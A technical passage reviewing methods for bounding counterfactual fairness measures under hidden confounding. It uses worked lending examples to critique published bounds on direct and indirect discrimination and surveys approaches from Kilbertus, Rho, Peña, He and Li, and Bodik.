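*Causal programming* (Brulé, 2018) describes identification as finding a formula that computes a query from known probabilities in every model the assumptions allow. An interventional bound can be converted when such a formula for the counterfactual query contains only observed probabilities and probabilities under a single intervention. The auditor then substitutes the bounds for the unknown interventional terms. The result is as sharp as the original bound if there is only one such term, as in the two-group identity, while a result from several terms is valid but not always sharp. Direct and indirect effects raise this problem because they use nested counterfactuals.

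Finding the formula by hand can be hard, so researchers have developed algorithms for it. The ID* algorithm in Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) takes a causal diagram and a query. It builds a single graph of all the hypothetical situations in the query, merging variables that must have the same value across situations. It then splits the graph into parts and, if possible, expresses each part in terms of interventional probabilities. A companion algorithm, IDC*, handles queries that condition on what actually happened. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (2022) describes software that runs both.

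*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) extends this to nested counterfactuals and lets the analyst list which observational and experimental data are available. Its algorithm returns a formula for the query if the diagram and those data identify it, and otherwise reports failure.

If the lender recorded birthplace and there were no other confounders, for example, the diagram would justify

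P(y_0 | A = 1) = Σ_z P(y | A = 0, z)·P(z | A = 1).

This averages group 0's approval rates, which are 80% for city-born and 40% for country-born applicants, weighting them by group 1's shares of 75% and 25%. The result is 70%, and no experiment is needed. The method works for any number of groups.

If birthplace is missing, the diagram shows only that group affects the decision and that the two share a hidden cause. It doesn't show how many groups there are. No formula works for every number of groups, so an algorithm that uses only the diagram must report failure even when experimental data are available. An auditor who knows there are only two groups can still use the identity.

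## Can direct and indirect discrimination be bounded through interventions?

Suppose the original lender starts recording whether each file is complete but still omits birthplace. Files are incomplete for 20% of applicants in group 0 and 60% in group 1. In both groups, the lender approves 65% of applicants with complete files and 40% of those with incomplete ones. If there were no hidden causes, incomplete files would account for the whole ten-point gap in approval rates, and the lender's decisions would not depend directly on group.

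The lender raises the approval threshold by 0.1 for group 1, but the records don't show this because more of group 1 is city-born, and the lender's preference for city-born applicants exactly offsets the penalty within each kind of file. A neutral lender that approved anyone with N > 0.35 + 0.25·M would produce identical records.

The two lenders differ in the direct effect for group 1,

DE_{1,0}(y | 1) = P(y_{0, m_1} | A = 1) − P(y | A = 1).

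The direct effect is how much group 1's approval rate would change if the lender treated its members as group 0 but left their files as they are. It is +10 points at the original lender and zero at the neutral one. Schröder and colleagues bound such effects by rewriting them in terms of interventions and then applying a sensitivity model to each part.

### Three kinds of hidden cause

Their model allows hidden causes that link the protected attribute to the decision, to the mediator or to the covariates. At the original lender, birthplace links the attribute to the decision. Distance from the nearest branch would link it to the mediator if members of group 1 lived further away and their documents arrived late as a result. A hidden cause that links the attribute to the covariates does no harm by itself, because the auditor can compare applicants who have the same recorded covariates. The sensitivity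 parameter Γ_Y limits hidden causes that link the attribute to the decision, and Γ_M limits those that link it to the mediator.

The model makes the strong assumption that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the decision. Disordered finances, for example, could make an applicant both late with documents and a poor risk. If rural post delayed documents, birthplace would affect the group, the file and the decision, and the bounds would no longer apply.

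### Counterfactual unnesting

The nested counterfactual y_{0, m_1} combines a decision under A = 0 with the file each applicant would have under A = 1. The unnesting theorem in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* separates the two by listing the possible files:

P(y_{0, m_1}) = Σ_m P(Y_{0,m} = y, M_1 = m).

Here Y_{0,m} is the decision with group set to 0 and the file to m. The theorem holds in every structural causal model because each applicant has exactly one value of M_1 and so appears in exactly one term of the sum.

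Each term is still a joint probability across two settings of A. The same paper proves that such a probability splits into separate factors wherever the variables share no hidden cause. If the file and the decision share none, the result is

P(y_{0, m_1}) = Σ_{z,m} P(y | do(A = 0), m, z) · P(m | do(A = 1), z) · P(z).

Each factor now involves a single setting of A, so a sensitivity model can bound it. This is how Schröder and colleagues reduce the problem from level three (counterfactuals) to level two (interventions).

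### Cross-world independence

Multiplying the two factors requires the cross-world independence assumption, which *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) examines in detail. In the lender example, this means that among applicants with the same covariates, the file a person would have as a member of group 1 is independent of whether the lender would approve them, with a given file, as a member of group 0.

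The assumption can fail even when the mediator and the decision have no common cause in either group. Suppose officers ask for missing documents by phone in group 1 and by letter in group 0. Before deciding, they phone only the applicants in group 0 to check their details, and refuse those who don't answer. A person who ignores the phone would be more likely to have an incomplete file if they were in group 1, and more likely to be refused if they were in group 0. Within each group, phone habits directly affect only the file or only the decision, so data from either group would show no confounding between the two.

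James Robins and Thomas Richardson constructed a case with this structure, and Andrews and Didelez give it a medical form. A gene slows people's walking unless they have had a knee replacement, in which case it causes scarring that lowers their quality of life. The usual formula would give the wrong answer for how much of the operation's benefit comes from faster walking, even with a randomised trial. In simulations with 327,680 combinations of plausible parameters, the error in the direct effect for a yes-or-no outcome was small in absolute terms, at most 4 percentage points, but reached almost 70% in relative terms.

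*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) traces the controversy to how Pearl's and Robins's causal models treat independence across settings. In Pearl's model, each variable has its own independent source of randomness, and cross-world independence follows if the diagram contains no common causes. Robins's model includes assumptions about only one setting of A at a time, so it does not imply cross-world independence. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Pearl saw cross-world independence as the assumption needed to combine the results of two separate experiments into a nested effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) objects that no physical experiment can ensure it. To check it, one would have to observe a person under one setting, return everything to its starting point, and observe the same person under the other.

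Schröder and colleagues need the assumption too. They assume that no hidden cause, including phone habits, affects both the mediator and the decision. Neither Γ_M nor Γ_Y measures how strongly this assumption is violated, so an auditor who correctly sets both parameters to 1 can still get the wrong answer.

Robins and Richardson also derived bounds that do not assume cross-world independence. Suppose the neutral lender's records came from a lottery that assigned group labels, so that group had no common cause with anything. If the lender treated all applicants as group 0, it would approve 65% of them if every file were complete and 40% if every file were incomplete. As members of group 1, 40% of applicants would have complete files and 60% incomplete. If the lender's decisions on applicants as group 0 are independent of whether their files would be complete as group 1, the nested approval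 rate is 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40%, or 50%, and the direct effect is zero. Without that assumption, the auditor does not know how many of the 65% approved with complete files are among the 40% who would have them as group 1, or how many of the 40% approved with incomplete files are among the other 60%. By the Fréchet limits, the nested rate is between 5% and 80%, and the direct effect is between −45 and +30 points.

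An auditor can narrow this range with other assumptions, such as that group has the same direct effect on a given person whatever the mediator's value. Yes-or-no decisions rarely satisfy this assumption. At the original lender, for example, a city-born applicant with N = 0.2 and a complete file would lose approval by moving to group 1, but the same applicant with an incomplete file would be refused in either group.

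Robins and Richardson's other proposal changes the question by splitting the attribute into two parts, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only through other paths. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) notes that the resulting "separable" effects require independence only within a single world, though a hypothetical one. The split is easy to picture for the lender, because an experimenter could show its two officers different labels and count the approvals. It is harder to picture for race when the mediator is something like a criminal record, which builds up over years.

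### The term that splitting by group leaves behind

The unnested formula covers all applicants, but the direct effect concerns group 1. Schröder and colleagues therefore use the two-group identity, which subtracts the other group's share and divides by P(A = 1). For a single altered decision, the subtracted share came from the records. Here it is P(y_{0, m_1}, A = 0), the share of all applicants who belong to group 0 and would be approved with the files they would have had in group 1. This share combines how the lender actually decides on these people with files that nobody saw.

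If group and file share no hidden cause, members of group 0 would have had the same files as members of group 1 with the same covariates. The term is then identified:

P(y_{0, m_1}, A = 0) = P(A = 0) · Σ_{z,m} P(y | A = 0, m, z) · P(m | A = 1, z) · P(z | A = 0).

If they do share one, no formula can recover it from the records. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* shows that a joint factor for the mediator and the attribute is identified only when people's actual group matches the setting that determines their mediator.

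The formula that Schröder and colleagues print for the direct effect reads, for group 1,

DE^±_{1,0}(y | 1) = [1 / P(A = 1)] · Σ_{z,m} P^±(y | m, z, A = 0) · P^±(m | z, A = 1) · P(z)
 − [P(A = 0) / P(A = 1)] · Σ_{z,m} P(y | m, z, A = 0) · P(m | z, A = 1) · P(z)
 − P(y | A = 1),

where P^± marks an upper or lower sensitivity bound. Its second line is the subtracted term, and it contains two mistakes. It averages over the covariates of all applicants, P(z), when the people concerned are members of group 0. It also treats the term as known when Γ_M is above 1.

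### Averaging over the wrong people

The first mistake matters even when nothing is hidden. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are city-born, 80% of the city-born and 20% of the country-born belong to group 1, and the lender approves exactly the city-born. Group plays no part in the decision, so the direct effect is zero. With both parameters at 1, the sensitivity bounds equal the observed rates, and the printed formula reduces to

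Σ_{z,m} P(y | m, z, A = 0) · P(m | z, A = 1) · P(z) − P(y | A = 1).

This gives 50% − 80%, or −30 percentage points. The formula compares an approval rate for all applicants with one for group 1, so it counts a difference in birthplace as direct discrimination.

At the original lender, with birthplace now recorded, the formula gives a direct effect of +2 points for group 1 instead of +10, so an auditor with complete data would miss most of the penalty.

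Replacing P(z) in the second line with P(z | A = 0) fixes the error. At Γ = 1, the first two lines then average over P(z | A = 1), as the standard formula does, and the two examples give 0 and +10. The indirect effect needs the same change in its corresponding term. The spurious effect is correct as printed. The conference page for Schröder and colleagues' paper lists no correction. Their experiments would be unaffected if their code uses the right weights.

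### An interval where the data give a single number

The second mistake is the claim by Schröder and colleagues that all their bounds are sharp. Suppose that, for the neutral lender, a hidden cause may link group and file, with Γ_M = 1.2, but none links group and decision. The direct effect for group 1 is then identified, because its members' files are on record and group 0's records show how the lender treats such files. At group 0's rates, the lender would approve 65% of the 80 group 1 members with complete files and 40% of the 120 with incomplete ones, or 100 in all. This is the number it did approve, so the direct effect is zero.

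The printed formula gives an interval from −6.7 to +8.0 points. Suppose the lender treated all 1,000 applicants as members of group 0 but used the files they would have in group 1. It would approve 100 of the 200 members of group 1. Between 52% and 66.7% of the 800 members of group 0 would have incomplete files, so it would approve between 387 and 416 of them, for a total of between 487 and 516. The formula fixes group 0's approvals at 400 and assigns all the uncertainty to group 1, even though group 1's approvals are known to be 100. This gives group 1 between 87 and 116 approvals, or a rate of 43.3% to 58%.

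The upper and lower limits are also in the right order only if higher values of the mediator favour approval. If M = 1 denotes an incomplete file, the printed upper limit is −6.7 and the printed lower limit is +8.0.

### Bounds that use the observed files

Both problems disappear if the auditor never averages over group 0 in the first place. Members of group 1 already have the files they would have as members of group 1, so the direct effect is

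DE_{1,0}(y | 1) = Σ_{z,m} P(Y_{0,m} = y | A = 1, m, z) · P(m, z | A = 1) − P(y | A = 1).

Only the first factor is unknown. It is the share of group 1's members with a given file and covariates whom the lender would approve as group 0. An auditor can apply Tan's condition to each such category, with Γ_Y as the parameter. If p is group 0's approval rate in the category, the limits are

lowest: max{p/Γ_Y, 1 − Γ_Y·(1 − p)}, highest: min{Γ_Y·p, 1 − (1 − p)/Γ_Y}.

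Γ_M does not appear in the resulting bounds, which are sharp for this condition because the categories can reach their limits independently. Γ_Y limits the difference between the two groups' members whatever its source. It therefore also covers any failure of cross-world independence, so it may have to be larger.

The indirect effect, IE_{0,1}(y | 1), does require files that nobody saw. It is group 1's approval rate as group 0 with the files its members have, minus the rate with the files they would have had as group 0. If file and decision share no hidden cause within group 1, it equals

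Σ_{z,m} P(Y_{0,m} = y | A = 1, z) · [P(m | A = 1, z) − P(M_0 = m | A = 1, z)] · P(z | A = 1).

The same approval rates multiply both sets of files. Schröder and colleagues instead bound the two halves of the difference separately, setting these rates to their highest values in one half and their lowest in the other, which no single model can do. For example, if every file in both groups were complete, group could not affect decisions through files, and the indirect effect would be zero. With the lender's usual approval rates of 60% and 50% and Γ_Y = 1.2, the printed formula still gives an interval from −14.7 to +14.7 points.

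The table compares the two methods for group 1, in percentage points, using the records that the original and neutral lenders share. There are no covariates, so the mistake about averages does not affect the figures. The printed limits assume the favourable coding of the mediator.

| Γ_M | Γ_Y | Direct effect, printed | Direct effect, from observed files | Indirect effect, printed | Indirect effect, from observed files |
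|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | −6.7 to 8.0 | 0 | −17.5 to −1.0 | −10.8 to −9.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −6.8 to 7.1 | −6.8 to 7.1 | −23.1 to 4.1 | −15.0 to −4.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −13.4 to 15.0 | −6.8 to 7.1 | −30.5 to 12.9 | −16.3 to −3.6 |

With both parameters at 1.2, the printed interval for the indirect effect includes zero, while the narrower one shows that the lender's handling of files lowers group 1's approval rate. The true indirect effect is −10 at both lenders. Neither method can show whether there is a direct penalty, and at the original lender both depend on a false assumption, because its direct effect of +10 requires Γ_Y to be at least 1.4. At 1.4, the range from observed files is −12.5 to +13.6.

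The general strategy of Schröder and colleagues works because a nested effect can be rewritten in terms that a sensitivity model bounds, provided that the file and the decision share no hidden cause. Problems arise from converting a population average back into an effect on one group and from bounding related terms separately.

The paper's supplement extends the method to FACE, the total effect on all applicants, but the printed lower bound is the upper bound with its sign reversed. For the lender at Γ = 1.2, with no mediator, the formulas give limits of +1.7 and −1.7 points, whereas the correct range is −18.0 to −1.7.

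### Training a model within the bounds

Schröder and colleagues also use their bounds to train prediction models. A neural network predicts the outcome from the attribute, covariates and mediators. During training, an algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the network's predictions. If any bound is further from zero than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm penalizes the network, adjusting the penalty until all the bounds are within the tolerance. Two other networks, trained beforehand, estimate how common each group and each mediator value is. The mediators must be discrete, so the researchers suggest dividing continuous ones into categories or using a discrete proxy.

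Predictions are easier to analyse than human decisions because the network has no hidden inputs. A hidden cause of both group and outcome cannot change the network's prediction for a given record, so only the mediator needs sensitivity bounds, as Schröder and colleagues note.

An auditor can compute the direct effect of group on the predictions without bounds by taking group 1's records, changing the group entry, running the network again and averaging the changes in its predictions. The mediators keep their actual values, so this gives the exact effect in those records whatever the hidden causes are. Only the indirect and spurious effects depend on mediator values that nobody observed.

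### Simulated data

To test the method, Schröder and colleagues simulated two settings, each with one binary attribute, covariate, mediator and outcome. A hidden cause affects the attribute and the outcome in the first setting, and the attribute and the mediator in the second. They drew 20,000 samples for each setting and "confounding level" Φ, which ranged from 1 to 4, and trained on 60% of them. They compared a standard network, a "fair naïve" network that assumes no hidden causes, and their own "fair robust" network.

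At Φ = 2 in the first setting, the bounds on the three effects were as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Fair naïve | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fair robust | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Both fair networks greatly reduce the indirect effect. The robust network does better on the direct effect, but five runs are weak evidence of a difference because the naïve network's result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. This setting also has no hidden common cause of the attribute and the mediator, so all three effects of the predictions are identified and the robust network's protection against such confounding is not needed.

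Its accuracy fell more. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Φ in the first setting | Standard | Fair naïve | Fair robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

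At Φ = 3, the robust network is barely better than chance. A network that gave everyone the same prediction would satisfy all three fairness constraints, so small effects at this accuracy show little. In the second setting, the robust network's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.74, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for the standard one. The drop was smaller in a further test with four continuous covariates, where the robust network scored above 0.95 at three of the four levels. However, that test used a tolerance of 0.5, which allows effects of up to 50 percentage points.

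Schröder and colleagues also combine accuracy and fairness in a "utility", defined as half the AUC minus half the average worst-case effect. The bounds above imply a utility of about 0.34 for the standard network at Φ = 2. They report −0.74, which is impossible under their definition if the effects lie between −1 and 1, as differences between probabilities must.

### Does a higher Φ mean more confounding?

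The hidden cause U follows a normal distribution with mean Φ and variance e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Raising Φ therefore shifts everyone's U by the same amount and doesn't change the differences between people, which are the source of confounding.

In both settings, the log-odds of having A = 1 are 5Z − U. At every Φ, U changes these odds by a factor of at most 1.3 for about 95% of people. Φ does change how common the attribute is. Among people with Z = 0, the share with A = 1 falls from 27% at Φ = 1 to about 2% at Φ = 4. The researchers also keep all probabilities between 2% and 98%, which removes much of U's influence on the attribute for one value of Z at each end of the range. Comparisons across Φ therefore show how the method behaves as base rates change, but they show little about stronger confounding.

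The confounding is also very weak. In the first setting, the average U differs between the two groups by no more than about 0.018 among people with the same Z. One unit of U changes the probability of a positive outcome by at most 25 percentage points, so the hidden cause can bias the direct effect by less than half a point. Schröder and colleagues report that estimates ignoring hidden causes differ from the true effects, and cite this as a reason to use their bounds. But any sizeable difference in the direct effect must have another cause. At Φ = 2, averaging over the wrong people, as the printed formula does, would cause errors of about 6 points for one group and 9 for the other.

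The bounds contained the true effects whenever the sensitivity parameter was large enough. With so little confounding, this is a weak test of whether the bounds are valid, and it does not test whether they are sharp.

### Prison sentences

The researchers also applied their method to the 2016 US Survey of Prison Inmates. They selected people imprisoned for drug offences with sentences of up to a year, and trained networks to predict sentence length in months. The protected attribute was race, coded as white or non-white, and the mediator was the severity of earlier convictions. The unobserved confounders were the prisoner's citizenship and their family's criminal history.

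The standard network predicted much longer sentences for non-white prisoners. The robust network, trained with Γ = 2 and a tolerance of zero, predicted similar sentences for both groups, but the mean squared error rose from 3.2 to 5.0. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the true effects in real data are unknown, so the results cannot be compared with them. Similar average predictions show that the network comes close to demographic parity, but direct, indirect and spurious effects could still be present and cancel each other out. The mediator assumption is also doubtful here. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood could both lengthen a person's record and lead to more serious charges in the current case, which would make it a hidden cause of both mediator and outcome.

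## How can a counterfactual fairness measure be bounded directly?

Schröder and colleagues bound a counterfactual effect by first rewriting it in terms of interventions. Other researchers work with the counterfactual directly, asking how much a fairness measure varies among the structural causal models that fit the records. The result depends on which models they allow, and especially on how those models link one person's outcomes in different groups.

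### Correlated errors in an additive model

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) keep a complete set of equations in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their additive noise model, each variable equals a function of its recorded causes plus a normally distributed error. A hidden common cause of two variables makes their errors correlated, so the correlation p measures the strength of confounding.

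The method tests a predictor that someone has already designed to be counterfactually fair. In the main example, a law school predicts students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and their admission test scores. Race may affect both, and earlier grades may affect test scores. For these two variables, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the equations with uncorrelated errors, compute each student's two errors, and train the predictor on the errors alone. Race does not affect the errors in this model, so the predictor is counterfactually fair.
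2. Fit the same equations again with the correlation between the errors fixed at p.
3. In this second model, change each student's race, keep their errors, and recompute their grades and test score.
4. Give the altered records to the original predictor and average the squared changes in its predictions. This average is the "counterfactual unfairness".

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for different values of p gives a curve. With two variables, the largest unfairness within a limit on p occurs at that limit.

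With more variables, the number of combinations of correlations grows exponentially, and some combinations are impossible. For example, if two variables are uncorrelated, they cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with a third. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent, which changes all the correlations in small steps that increase unfairness, while keeping each within the limit. This search can stop at a local maximum, so the true worst case may be higher than the value it finds. Their formula for the correlations may also produce an impossible combination.

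The two-variable procedure was tested on records of US law students, and the general one on the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service. The task in the survey was to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. Both curves of unfairness against correlation rise quickly at low correlations, flatten, and rise again near the maximum. At every correlation, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without.

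That comparison is weak evidence for the fair predictor because the researchers scored the ordinary predictors differently. They measured how far the ordinary predictions were from the fair ones on the actual records, so an ordinary predictor could get a worse score simply by being more accurate.

### Why correlated errors need not change the counterfactual

Neither experiment includes a hidden cause of race itself. The correlations link only variables that race may affect, and in an additive model this kind of confounding need not matter at all. Suppose the first model finds

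grades = 3.2 − 0.2·A + error, test score = 22 − A + 5·grades + error.

A student in group 1 has grades of 3.4 and a test score of 40, so the errors are +0.4 and +2. As a member of group 0, this student would have grades of 3.6 and a score of 22 + 18 + 2 = 42.

Now suppose that a hidden cause, such as the quality of the student's school, accounts for two of the five points by which scores rise with each grade point. The test equation that fits the same records is then

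test score = 28.4 − 1.4·A + 3·grades + error.

The student's second error becomes +2.8, and the score as a member of group 0 is 28.4 + 10.8 + 2.8, again 42. The correlation changes how much of the group effect acts through grades but leaves the total effect unchanged. The same happens for every student and every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 if the analyst fits the equations by ordinary least squares and each equation can include all the terms in the earlier ones.

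Under those conditions the predictor stays exactly fair, so the unfairness in the two experiments must have another source. One possible source is the penalty on large coefficients that Kilbertus and colleagues add when they fit the models. They suspect that a slight misspecification caused the early rise in the law school curve and that numerical instability caused the late one. A hidden cause of both race and grades could change the counterfactual, and such a cause is closer to what Γ limits in the lending example.

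The additive form also implies that people keep their ranks across settings, which no data can settle. As De Lara noted, this follows because the noise term stays the same in every setting. An auditor who models the lender's decisions with an additive score and no confounding therefore gets a flip rate of 10%, the lowest value that the approval rates allow, by assumption.

### Hidden causes with finitely many states

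Rho and colleagues need only a causal diagram and recorded variables that take finitely many values. They assume no equations, and hidden causes can take any values and act in any way the diagram allows. They can still search through all such models because a hidden cause matters only through its effect on the recorded variables.

With only group and decision on record, each applicant belongs to one of eight types, defined by their group and by the decisions they would get in each group. The birthplace model has a continuous variable N, yet only six types occur in it. A population with five types can reproduce both the lender's records and the flip rate of 20%:

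| Type, per 1,000 applicants | Birthplace model | Five-type version |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, approved in either group | 320 | 280 |
| Group 0, approved only as group 0 | 160 | 200 |
| Group 0, refused in either group | 320 | 320 |
| Group 1, approved in either group | 100 | 100 |
| Group 1, approved only as group 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Group 1, refused in either group | 60 | 100 |

Five types are always enough here. The records fix four shares, but only three are free because the four add up to 100%. The flip rate is a fourth number to match, and Carathéodory's theorem implies that a mixture of at most five types can match any four such numbers. Four binary variables have 16 combinations of values, which give 15 free shares. Adding the fairness measure makes 16 numbers to match, so 17 hidden states are enough. Rho and colleagues prove that limiting the number of hidden states in this way excludes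 no possible value of the measure.

The guarantee covers one measure at a time. In the five-type version, the lender would approve 50% of group 1 applicants whichever group they were in, so the effect on group 1 is zero instead of −20 points. Reproducing the −20-point effect would require a different small model.

### How the sampler works

The procedure first runs Fast Causal Inference, a causal discovery algorithm that uses patterns of independence in the data to find the causal diagrams that could explain those patterns. Diagrams that contradict background knowledge are removed. For each remaining diagram, a second algorithm draws models at random.

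The algorithm starts by giving every hidden state the same probability and randomly filling in the tables that determine each recorded variable from its causes. In every round, it assigns each record a hidden state that could have produced it, rebuilds the tables to match, and counts the records assigned to each state. It then draws new probabilities for the states from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 100%. This distribution combines the counts with a prior, which represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. The algorithm discards the early rounds and calculates the fairness measure for the model drawn in each remaining round. The reported interval covers the middle 95% of these results.

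Rho and colleagues tested this on 50,000 simulated observations of four binary variables, with 22 states for each hidden cause. The intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. The diagram they gave the sampler allowed hidden confounding, but the simulated process had none, so the test does not show how well the intervals perform when confounding is strong.

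### COMPAS risk scores

They then studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values, so that a high score, for instance, meant more than 5 out of 10. They kept 4,000 draws for each protected attribute and obtained these 95% intervals, in percentage points:

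| Comparison | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and other defendants | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

The direct effect is measured in the opposite direction from the others. For age, it is the change in the probability of a high score if the tool treated defendants over 30 as younger.

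The zeros for race come from the diagram, which has no causal path from race to the score. Under this assumption, the spurious effect equals the observed gap by definition. The interval from 23.5 to 27.7 is narrow because the data identify that gap, and its width reflects only the limited number of defendants. The narrow interval is not evidence that race has no effect on the score. An earlier illustrative diagram in the same paper includes an arrow from race to criminal record, because judges may treat the same conduct more strictly out of racial bias. Adding that arrow here would make the indirect effect uncertain and widen the interval for the spurious effect.

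Rho and colleagues also describe the spurious effect as the increase in risk that other defendants would face had they been African-American. But their diagram implies that this change would not affect any score. The spurious effect compares different people, who differ in hidden causes such as where they live.

The intervals for age and sex are much wider, and incomplete convergence may be part of the reason. The observed age gap implied by the sampler's models ranges from −34.0 to −14.1 points, even though this gap can be calculated directly from the records. The corresponding range for race, from the same dataset, is only 4 points wide. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that sampling was more difficult for sex.

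They conclude that being over 30 directly lowers the score, although the interval for this effect among defendants under 30, −23.5 to +0.1 points, includes zero. When they applied Kusner's criterion to young defendants with more than two prior offences, being older raised the probability of a high score by 2.9 to 36.7 points for minor charges and 1.2 to 25.4 for serious ones. The sampler did not converge for those with fewer prior offences. The criteria measure different effects, so both findings could be true, but an auditor could not summarise them as a single effect of age.

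### What a 95% interval means here

More data usually make a Bayesian prior less important, but not for a quantity that the data don't determine. Suppose the auditor knows the lender's approval rates exactly and allows any amount of confounding. The flip rate can then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the auditor's prior treats every mix of the eight types as equally likely, the 95% interval runs from 18% to 82%. A Dirichlet prior that favours even mixes, with its parameter set to 10 instead of 1, gives an interval of about 37% to 63%. Both intervals use the same records, and more records of the same kind would not make them agree.

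A 95% interval therefore contains 95% of the prior's weight among the models that fit the data. It is not a worst-case bound, and a lender with a flip rate of 5% would fall outside both intervals. Rho and colleagues show that if the analyst keeps all the draws instead of the middle 95%, the interval approaches the worst-case bounds as the data grow. With a finite number of draws, the lowest and highest values can still miss the extremes. If several diagrams remain, the method weights them equally, and this choice also affects the result.

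### Limiting confounding alone

*Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (Peña, 2023) calculates worst-case bounds for the two parts of the flip rate, benefit and harm. In medical terms, benefit is the share of people who would survive only if treated, and harm is the share who would survive only if untreated. The sensitivity parameters are the highest and lowest survival rates, with and without treatment, in any subgroup defined by the hidden cause. They limit how strongly the hidden cause affects the outcome, whereas Γ limits how strongly it is linked to the treatment.

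In Peña's invented example, 42% of people would survive if everyone received the treatment and 12% if nobody did. An analyst who has the correct parameter values but not those two rates can conclude that the treatment benefits between 15% and 65% of people and harms between 0% and 18%. Knowing the two rates narrows these ranges to 30% to 42% and 0% to 12%. The share who benefit exceeds the share harmed by 30 points, so the flip rate, which is the sum of the two shares, lies between 30% and 54% even when confounding adds no uncertainty.

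Maringgele limits confounding in another way, by restricting how much information the hidden cause can carry, as measured by its entropy. The thesis extends this method from average effects to the probability of necessity and sufficiency, and finds that it helps when confounding is weak. The method also has no parameter for the relation between a person's two outcomes.

### A parameter for the relation between two decisions

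A copula is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. In the lending example, a Gaussian copula assigns each applicant two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, one for each group they could belong to. The lender approves the top 60% of scores under A = 0 and the top 50% under A = 1. With these approval rates fixed, the value of ρ determines the flip rate.

Balgi and colleagues also use a copula, but theirs measures confounding. Their network uses the same hidden value to calculate a person's outcome in both settings, which preserves ranks. An analyst who computed a flip rate from the network would be assuming the equivalent of ρ = 1 between the two outcomes, regardless of the amount of confounding.

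He and Li (2026), in *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes*, vary both kinds of dependence. They study outcomes with ordered levels, such as answers on a five-point scale, and estimate the share of people who would do better under treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, this share is one of the two parts of the flip rate. They find the range of each outcome's distribution at a given value of Rosenbaum's version of Γ, then put the extremes into the copula.

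Applying the same steps to the lender with Tan's Γ gives these flip rates:

| Correlation ρ | Flip rate at Γ = 1 | Flip rate at Γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | 82% to 98.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 48.5% to 51.5% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 32.6% to 36.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.7% to 18.0% |
| Not limited | 10% to 90% | 1.7% to 98.3% |

The ranges at intermediate correlations are valid but may be slightly too wide. An auditor who limits only Γ learns little about the flip rate. Limiting only ρ is not enough either, because even at ρ = 1, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 58% if confounding is unlimited. If the auditor can justify assuming both that Γ is at most 1.2 and that ρ is at least 0.5, the flip rate is between 1.7% and 36.1%.

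He and Li applied their method to a Chinese survey to study whether being an only child affects mental health. Their main measure was the share of people who would be better off as an only child minus the share who would be worse off. Bounds without a copula included zero for every outcome and subgroup. With a copula, six combinations of outcome and subgroup showed harm at every dependence strength they tried, and that finding held until Γ reached a value between 1.29 (anxiety among urban men) and 1.83 (desperation among urban women). The extra precision comes from the copula assumption and would disappear for a yes-or-no outcome, where the difference between the two shares is the average effect and does not depend on ρ.

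In He and Li's simulations, the strength of the dependence mattered more than the copula family. At a sample size of 1,000, using the wrong family produced almost no bias if the strength was correct. Assuming too strong a dependence led to underestimating the share by 2.6 percentage points, even with the correct family. He and Li advise reporting results in terms of Kendall's τ, a scale shared by different families that measures how often two quantities put pairs of people in the same order.

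### Where a value of ρ could come from

Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, uses ρ to predict what a particular person's outcome would have been. If outcomes are equally spread out in both settings, the prediction is

average in the other setting + ρ · (actual outcome − average in the actual setting).

Suppose a lender offers loans averaging $18,000 to group 1 and $20,000 to group 0, and a member of group 1 receives $12,000. The loan predicted for that person as a member of group 0 is $14,000 if ρ = 1, $17,000 if ρ = 0.5, and $20,000 if ρ = 0. Bodik points out that many common methods implicitly set ρ to 1 or 0. Adding the average effect to a person's actual outcome amounts to ρ = 1, and predicting from covariates alone amounts to ρ = 0.

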